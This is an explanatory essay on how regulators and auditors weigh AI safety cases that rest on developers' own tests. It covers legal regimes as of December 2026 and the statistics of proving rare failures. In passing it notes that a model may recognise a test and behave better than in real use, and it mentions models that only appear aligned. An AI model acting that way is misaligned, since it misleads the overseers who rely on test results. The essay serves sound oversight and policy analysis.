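# How regulators and auditors weigh safety cases built on the developer's own test evidence

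## What is a safety case, and why does its evidence come from the developer?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system should count as safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator will not license them without one. The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to do the same since about 2024. In AI, the company that wants to release a model usually writes the argument and also designs, runs, selects and reports the tests behind it. A regulator or outside auditor then has to decide how much weight to give a case whose author stands to gain from a favourable answer.

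### The parts of a safety case

Much of the vocabulary used in discussions of AI safety cases comes from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and a small invented example shows how these fit together.

Suppose a company wants to put a new model into a consumer chat product, but the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The company's *claim* is that the model, in this product and with its output filter switched on, will not give users usable help of that kind. This wording limits the claim's scope, so it does not cover a version for laboratories without the filter, or next year's model. Because "will not" cannot mean "never", the claim also needs an objective, which the company sets at no more than one usable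 answer in 10,000 dangerous requests. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues offer an objective that refers to the harm itself, requiring the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to be below one in ten million per year.

The *evidence* consists of two test results. The company's biologists wrote 2,000 dangerous requests, and the model gave usable help on none of them. Staff then planted 100 harmful answers, and the filter caught 97. An *argument* is needed to connect these results to real users and so to the claim. The company argues that its 2,000 requests resemble what a malicious user would type, so refusal in the test predicts refusal in use. It also argues that the filter will stop most of the harmful answers the model still gives.

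A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step of the argument or a piece of evidence. For example, the staff who scored the answers may have overlooked a correct but oddly worded protocol, which would make the evidence unreliable. All 2,000 requests may have been single messages in English, while real attackers hold long conversations and switch languages. In that case the evidence would be sound, but the argument from it to the claim would fail. If the company adds web search to the product next month as planned, the claim will describe a system that nobody tested. Evidence rarely proves a safety claim outright, as Buhl and colleagues note, so the quality of a case depends a good deal on whether its authors looked for defeaters and answered the ones they found.

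A safety case differs from a folder of test results because the company must argue for an outcome. A developer that has run every recommended test has followed a process, but it must still give reasons to think the remaining risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues also presume that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is not. A sceptical reviewer can therefore reject the case by raising one serious defeater that the company cannot answer, without having to show that the chat model is dangerous.

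### From nuclear plants to language models

The safety case developed in Britain after a series of accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to the 1957 Windscale fire, when a plutonium-producing reactor burned for several hours. Formal safety cases entered the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules. After further accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking through how its own plant might fail. Offshore oil had safety case regulations by 1992. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation,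 a standard way of diagramming the argument.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took up safety cases in August 2024, borrowing its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. AISI reasoned that existing models were too weak to pose certain severe risks, so capability tests were enough, but that stronger models might need other kinds of argument. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models. In November 2024, AISI published *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills for offensive hacking. Yet Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an AISI post of February 2025, that nobody could yet write a full and correct case for a frontier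 system. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

Part of the disagreement is over what AI developers should take from older industries. The 2024 paper by Buhl, Sett and colleagues justifies safety cases for AI partly by their use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering perspective, reply that this precedent supports AI safety cases only if developers adopt the techniques as well as the name. In the older practice, engineers identify hazards at the design stage, remove those they can, reduce the rest, record what risk remains and who accepts it, and keep the case current until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and a successful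 test is one step in the argument for its safety. On this view, an AI safety case that starts with the finished model and reports that testers found nothing wrong omits most of the argument. Their worked example covers weapons-related capabilities and models that only appear aligned with their developers' aims, and it sets out controls for each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also fault the AISI template for basing a claim of no novel cyberattack risk directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

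The criticism fits much of the AI literature, but it applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who call the case a living document that developers should begin during development and maintain after release. The older industries don't offer a fixed model to copy either. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, is revising the method. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents new guidance that should return cases to practical use, rather than leave them as documents that exist mainly to satisfy regulatory process. Feakins and colleagues call that failing "paper safety".

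The two camps also disagree about whether a third party should write a "risk case", an opposing argument that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as a way to counter confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their designers intended them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections rest on precedent and leave open whether a risk case would expose weak points in a one-sided safety case.

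### Who reads the case, and what they decide

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, impose penalties or stop a release. It decides whether the developer may go ahead, or whether the developer has met its duties. British nuclear inspectors use ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide to judging whether a licensee's case is adequate. For offshore platforms, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also carries out its own inspections and accident investigations, so it doesn't rely on the safety case alone. Whether an AI regulator can do the same depends on its statute.

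An auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes two activities in auditing, verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation). Under its definition, both require deep access to non-public information. If given the chat case, an auditor would decide whether to endorse the company's claims, and with how much confidence, but could not block the release.

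An evaluator tests a model or reviews a risk report, without necessarily auditing the company. It draws only the conclusions its own work supports. It might conclude, for example, that its staff could not get dangerous help from the chat model in two weeks of trying, or that a step in the argument does not hold. A public body can also be an evaluator. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in testing.

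Many potential readers of a safety case never see one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that it could build into its own, but developers do not currently provide one.

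### Why the developer supplies the tests

Brundage and colleagues liken self-assessment to companies grading their own homework, but there are strong reasons for it. The oldest, which isn't specific to AI, is that whoever creates a risk should have to justify it. In British nuclear regulation, the operator owns the safety case because it carries the legal duty. Under ONR's guide, owning the case includes understanding it and its assumptions and being able to use it to manage the plant. If the regulator wrote the case, the operator would be running a reactor on someone else's reasoning, and the regulator would have to judge its own work. For AI, the same principle means that the company that chose to build and release the chat model must show that it is safe, at its own expense, rather than wait for the state to prove it dangerous. The principle determines who has the burden of proof, but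 it doesn't give anyone the exclusive right to test. The international nuclear standards that ONR cites have the operator carry out the assessment and someone independent verify it before the regulator relies on it.

The developer also knows the system best. The team that trained the chat model knows which dangerous requests it used in training, which tricks got past earlier versions and where the filter is weak. Buhl and colleagues point out that some of this knowledge is tacit and might not reach a regulator even if the developer had a duty to share information. If Feakins and colleagues are right that a case should rest on decisions throughout development, the case depends even more on the developer, because only its staff were present when the training data was chosen.

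Good testing also requires access that companies have reasons to limit. An outsider who wants to repeat the chat test needs a near-identical copy of the model, the exact requests and the scoring rules. Probing the model's underlying abilities may also require a version with less safety training. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says assessors should receive only the minimum access they need, to protect training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It also warns that detailed accounts of safeguards could help attackers. The Forum represents companies with a stake in the matter, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, agree that many safety details are legitimately confidential. The 2,000 requests in the chat example are themselves hazardous, because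 they would show someone who wants the answers which questions to ask. Such risks are a better reason to keep evidence from the public than from a vetted auditor, since companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under strict terms.

AI systems change so often that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A company with its own testers and computers can rerun its 2,000 requests after every change. A regulator that insisted on running every test itself would either delay releases or end up with results for an outdated version. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with knowledge of a field such as biology. The Forum concludes that outside assessment can complement internal testing but cannot replace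 it.

### Error, selection and deceit

These reasons explain why the developer holds the evidence, but they give a sceptic no grounds for believing it. A sceptic may suspect that the developer is mistaken, shows only favourable results, or is being deceptive.

Even an honest developer can make mistakes in its safety evidence. Outsiders who repeat its tests may find implementation errors, biased scoring or a surprising sensitivity to small changes of wording, according to the Forum, and a test of weapon-making ability may turn out to measure general microbiology. Test results can also mislead the developer if the model recognises a test and behaves better there than it would in use. Barrett and colleagues add two newer sources of error: pressure to release quickly cuts scrutiny short, and AI tools now produce documents that look coherent without anyone behind them understanding the system.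 In its guide, ONR now expects operators to be open about where they have used AI in a safety case. Some critics blame the safety-case format itself. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, holds that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. The remedy for error is to have another competent team repeat the test or an expert check whether it measures the right thing.

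That remedy does not catch selective reporting. Suppose the company ran five sets of 2,000 requests, the model gave dangerous help in two of them, and the safety case includes only one of the three clean sets. Every number in the case is true, and an auditor who repeats the reported test will get the reported result. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists the selective use of supportive data among the common flaws that reviewers find. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The omission need not be planned, since they also describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. The reviewer therefore needs a complete record of the tests the company ran, including those it dropped.

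A company that is willing to deceive can also falsify the record. It might alter scores, or give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it will release, so that repeating the test would give the same misleading result. To address this doubt, the auditor needs evidence the company doesn't control, such as results from a test the company has never seen, run on a model the auditor can identify as the one the public will get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels relying less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level, and they judge the top two not yet feasible.

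## What must regulators and auditors accept today, and what may they demand?

A reviewer who suspects error, selective reporting or deceit needs legal power, or the company's consent, to investigate further. Safety laws generally follow one of two patterns. Under a licensing law, like the one for British nuclear plants, the operator must persuade the regulator before it may start, and the regulator can refuse simply because the safety case is unconvincing. Under a disclosure law, the company may go ahead once it has published the required documents, and the state can act only if it shows that the company broke a rule. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company under a licensing law and on the state under a disclosure law, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

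The table compares six AI regimes as of December 2026. Most are disclosure laws or voluntary arrangements.

| Regime | What the developer must submit | Outside testing or audit | What the reviewer may inspect | If the reviewer is not persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unredacted report on each model; more on request | Outside testing under the Code, with two exceptions | Documents, the model, source code | Further questions, own tests, orders, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
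| California | Published framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Optional; the company must disclose any | No right to inspect the model | No consequence without a breach; up to $1m per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Same framework and reports as California | Optional; the company must disclose any | Depends partly on future rules | No consequence without a breach |
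| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As California, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly audit of compliance; testing optional | Auditor: all materials reasonably necessary. State: redacted report | No consequence without a breach; up to $1m, then $3m |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | Voluntary | Whatever the company allows | No power to stop a release |
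| White House accord | No safety case | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No access terms among the dated pledges | No legal consequence |

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still satisfy the European Commission that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means.

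The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires something close to a safety case. For each model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the chat example, the report would have to state that the argument fails if the company adds web search. The signatory must also describe its tests and supply random samples of their inputs and outputs, which let the Office check the scoring to a limited extent. The Office receives all this unredacted, apart from anything that national security law protects. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 working days later, and the developer doesn't need approval to release the model.

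On paper, a signatory cannot rely on its own tests alone. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through assessment. The second is that the signatory searched for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions weaken the rule where a sceptic would most want independent testing. The signatory makes the safety comparison itself, largely from its own results, and a failed search could become a common excuse if, as the Frontier Model Forum holds, few outside organisations can do the work.

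The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching its duties, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A company that ran five sets of 2,000 requests and disclosed one clean set would therefore take a serious risk if the Office asked for all five.

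However, the Commission needs more than doubt before it can require a developer to add safeguards. The Office's evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. An unpersuasive Model Report gives the Office a reason to ask questions, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime.

### California and the ban on false statements

California came first among the American states, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The New York and Illinois laws use the same two thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that its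 model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways a model could contribute to such harm, including expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Under SB 53, the company must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving the results of its risk assessments and describing any involvement of outside evaluators. It can comply by including this information in a system card, the document that developers customarily publish about a model's tests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state its assessments of risk from its internal use of the models. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test anything, and it gives the state no right to test a model or read the records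 behind a published result.

The law protects against a motivated developer mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its own framework. The ban plainly covers falsified scores. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which may cover staff who honestly misjudged an oddly worded protocol. Both conditions must hold, so sincerity doesn't excuse a careless test. Selective reporting is harder, because the state's attorney general would have to argue that publishing one clean set of results out of five misled the public. The word "misleading" leaves room for that argument, but finding out that the other four sets exist would be more difficult than making it.

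Whistleblowers are the most likely source of such information, but the legislature narrowed their protection. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 protects employees who assess risk, but that protection would not cover an outside biologist who wrote the dangerous requests under contract and knew how many sets the company had run.

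Supporters call the design "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to check what the companies claim. The design is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy, and a law can do that without settling whether any one model is safe. For a reviewer who doubts the company, though, the checking is weak, because the state has good grounds to punish a lie but few means of its own to detect one. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

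### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a more demanding bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a duty to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The bill would also have let the attorney general read each company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that its broad duties were not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they align the act with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical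 frameworks and transparency reports.

With the change, reviewers lose the replicable records that would have let another team rerun the chat company's 2,000 requests, although those records might not have covered tests that the company left out of its assessment.

New York has a dedicated office for the law within its Department of Financial Services. In January 2026, before the law was amended, PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* described this office as the overseer and the attorney general as the enforcer. Davis Wright Tremaine says the amended law gives the department broad authority over both rulemaking and enforcement. The department may therefore eventually ask for more detail than California does.

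Illinois added a yearly outside audit requirement, which the other two states lack, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the House passed the Senate's text unanimously and without amendment.

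The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It has no duty to test a model, but it would be well placed to catch some selective reporting because the company must give it all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on company premises and take no copies. In its report, the auditor says whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses internal controls. The Act's ban on false or misleading statements, which has the same good-faith exemption as California's, is in the section the auditor must check. An auditor who found the four missing sets of requests would therefore have reason to report them.

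However, the company largely writes this standard itself. Its framework must describe how it sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the Act sets no minimum for any of these. If the company has promised a documented argument that risk stays below a stated level, a weak argument could count as a deviation. If it has promised only to take test results into account, the auditor can confirm that it did so and remain unconvinced that the model is safe. Vague promises are therefore safer for the company. It may also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

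State officials see less than the auditor. The company sends a copy of the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act entitles them only to a redacted report, even on request. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A missing audit, a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework can lead to a penalty, but an unfavourable audit is not in itself an offence. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty could reach about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's ceiling is 3% or more.

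One provision does look like a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The items the Act lists for this statement are names, addresses, owners and contact details, none of which bear on safety.

### Britain, where access is voluntary

The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and AISI depends on companies to let it test their models. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November.

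The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published in November, lists ten gaps in the British arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of evidence of safety before release. These two gaps are separate, because even if the chat company had published its safety case before releasing its model in Britain, nobody outside the company would have had the right to confirm it. The committee also finds that the state has no statutory power to obtain access to models or to restrict or halt their deployment, so any verification would depend on the company's cooperation and its result would not be binding.

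The committee is concerned about what happens when public and company assessments of a model differ. If AISI's testers got dangerous help from the chat model when the company's own staff had not, voluntary cooperation would not guarantee that the company would act. The committee believes that the government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm is one of the five approaches that the committee thinks may be necessary. Such a duty can move the burden of proof, as Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does. An employer accused under that Act of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not practicably have done more. An AI law drafted in the same way would make the chat company defend its precautions in court, but only after a prosecution had begun, and perhaps after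 the harm had occurred.

Committee reports don't bind the government, and this one acknowledges that most of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from a second parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. Parliament would therefore have to decide both what evidence developers must provide and which regulator receives it.

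### The White House accord and the federal bills

The US federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord containing four commitments without dates, and in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

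The order of these deadlines is awkward because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. None of the dated commitments gives an auditor a right to see particular records, or obliges a company to publish the findings or correct the problems found. The accord could still produce useful audits if the contracts grant wide access, but each company and the auditor it chooses will decide that.

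Several proposals would turn such promises into duties. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Evaluators working alongside the chat company's staff could see test sets as the staff ran them, including any the company later left out of the safety case. This would address selective reporting more directly than the state laws do. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix the deficiencies they find. Without that duty, the company would still decide whether the evaluator's evidence was good enough.

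The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make the government the evaluator. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires participation before release but not a good result, so a company would not have to prove its model safe, but it would lose control over who produces the evidence.

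That bill reduces the need to license private evaluators, since a federal department would run the programme. Where laws rely on private evaluators, someone must decide who is qualified, and the states have started first. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new measures in California and Virginia. California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write the standards. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how a state agency should license auditors. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American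 brokers regulate their own industry.

A licence would certify the evaluator's competence more than its results. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A licence would also not settle whether an auditor can be independent when the company hires and pays it.

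### Can a reviewer reject a case for being unpersuasive?

No AI regime in force makes release depend on a convincing safety case. Buhl and colleagues favour a presumption of danger, which would impose that condition.

The EU comes closest. Suppose the AI Office reads the chat company's Model Report and objects that all 2,000 requests were single messages in English. The company must answer the Office's formal questions. If the answers don't settle whether it has complied, the Office can test the model in other languages and over longer conversations. A poor justification may also show that the company failed in its duty to assess the risk, and the Commission can fine it for that failure. The Commission may request the withdrawal of a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which might cover a developer that repeatedly fails to justify the risk. But the Commission would have to defend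 a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and a developer can release a model while the Commission is silent or undecided.

In California and New York, the same objection has no legal force if the company described its tests truthfully and followed its own framework. An Illinois auditor could treat the narrow test set as a deviation only if the company had promised broader tests. AISI could raise the objection with the company and offer to run the missing tests. An auditor hired under the White House accord could do whatever its contract allows.

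Private auditors need no statute to withhold their endorsement. How much this harms the company depends on who finds out. In Illinois, the company must publish the auditor's conclusion on compliance, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving the report. Under the dated White House commitments, it could keep an unfavourable conclusion private.

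## How much could the developer's tests show if nobody doubted the developer?

Test results can prove only so much, even when nobody questions the company's honesty. Suppose the chat company ran only one set of 2,000 dangerous requests, scored every answer correctly and left nothing out. Finding no usable answers would still fall well short of showing that the model meets the company's objective of at most one usable answer per 10,000 requests.

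### What a clean run proves

Let p be the chance that the model fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the highest p still compatible with the results, meaning the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

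Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. If none of 600 patients had a seizure, the drug might still cause seizures in as many as one patient in 200.

For the chat company, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 15 usable answers in 10,000 dangerous requests. That is fifteen times its objective, and the company would need about 30,000 clean tests to show that it meets the objective. Suppose a company instead passes 3,000 tests that resemble everyday requests, which gives a bound of 0.1%. If the product handles a million requests a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

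The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the rule to 4.6, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the multiplier at 95% confidence rises from 3 to about 4.7.

### When 3,000 prompts are only 30 tests

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the company makes 3,000 prompts by putting 100 different substance names into each of 30 templates. If the model's answer depends almost entirely on the template, all 100 versions of a template pass or fail together. The company has then run only about 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is near 10% instead of 0.1%.

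Most test sets probably fall in between. Survey statisticians allow for clusters by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike the answers within a cluster are. With 100 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.1%. A reviewer who knows only the total can't make this correction. The random samples of test inputs that the EU's Code of Practice requires would at least let the reviewer see the templates.

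An assessor can also build doubt about whether the tests are independent into the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds for an assessor who states how strong that doubt is. The follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023), considers an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. Tests without failures raise the assessor's confidence at first. But if the assessor allows any chance that failures cluster together, confidence eventually peaks and then falls as more clean results arrive. A very long clean run could also mean that the tests were too easy or the scoring missed failures.

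If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that a reactor's protection software is faultless, and who gives clustering a 10% chance, may never get past about 87.5% confidence, however many tests the software passes. They also found cases in which a few failures justify more confidence than no failures would, because a failure shows that the tests can produce one. The chat company could get some of the same reassurance by mixing known harmful answers into those its biologists score.

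### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Software engineers met these limits long before language models existed. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than one in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could demonstrate that for software. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same confidence in the next billion hours, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

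Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, turned a similar requirement into test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They made an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing one copy would take 16 days.

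A chat model is closer to this exception than to a flight control system, because the company can run many copies in parallel and so test it on three million prompts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large test runs feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment, and whatever judges each result, could be trusted. If a biologist needs five minutes to score an answer, three million answers take about 125 working years. The company would have to use another AI model as the judge, and if that model overlooks a whole class of harmful answers, running more prompts won't reveal them.

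A good track record adds less assurance than one might hope. If a company's last n products all met their safety requirement, and the observer started with no opinion of its methods, the next product has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting its requirement too, according to Littlewood and Strigini. After ten safe models in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is not safe enough. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the eleventh resembles the first ten.

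One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how this happened at Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulator accepted the new figure based on how the software was built and analysed, and extensive testing supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

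The chat company's output filter is a second barrier of this kind. It caught 97 of 100 planted answers, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 7.6%. Multiplying this by the model's 0.15% gives roughly 1.1 usable answers in 10,000, which is close to the objective. But the multiplication assumes that the filter catches real harmful answers as reliably as planted ones. There is reason to doubt this, because Littlewood and Strigini note that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A request strange enough to get past the model's training may well produce an answer strange enough to get past the filter. If the filter missed half of such answers, the figure would be 7.5 in 10,000.

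### How much prior evidence must add

When testing alone can't provide the required confidence, the rest has to come from what the reviewer already knows about how the system was designed and built. A Bayesian reviewer expresses that knowledge as a probability for every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. Few experts can honestly supply so much detail. Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires a single statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%". The reviewer then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with that statement.

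If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails in at most 0.05% of uses, the most pessimistic reading before any tests is that it fails in exactly 0.05% of uses if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. If x is the expert's doubt and y is the claimed rate, the chance of failure on the next use is x + y − xy, or 1.05% here, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. To treat a system as failing at most once in 1,000 uses on this basis, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000.

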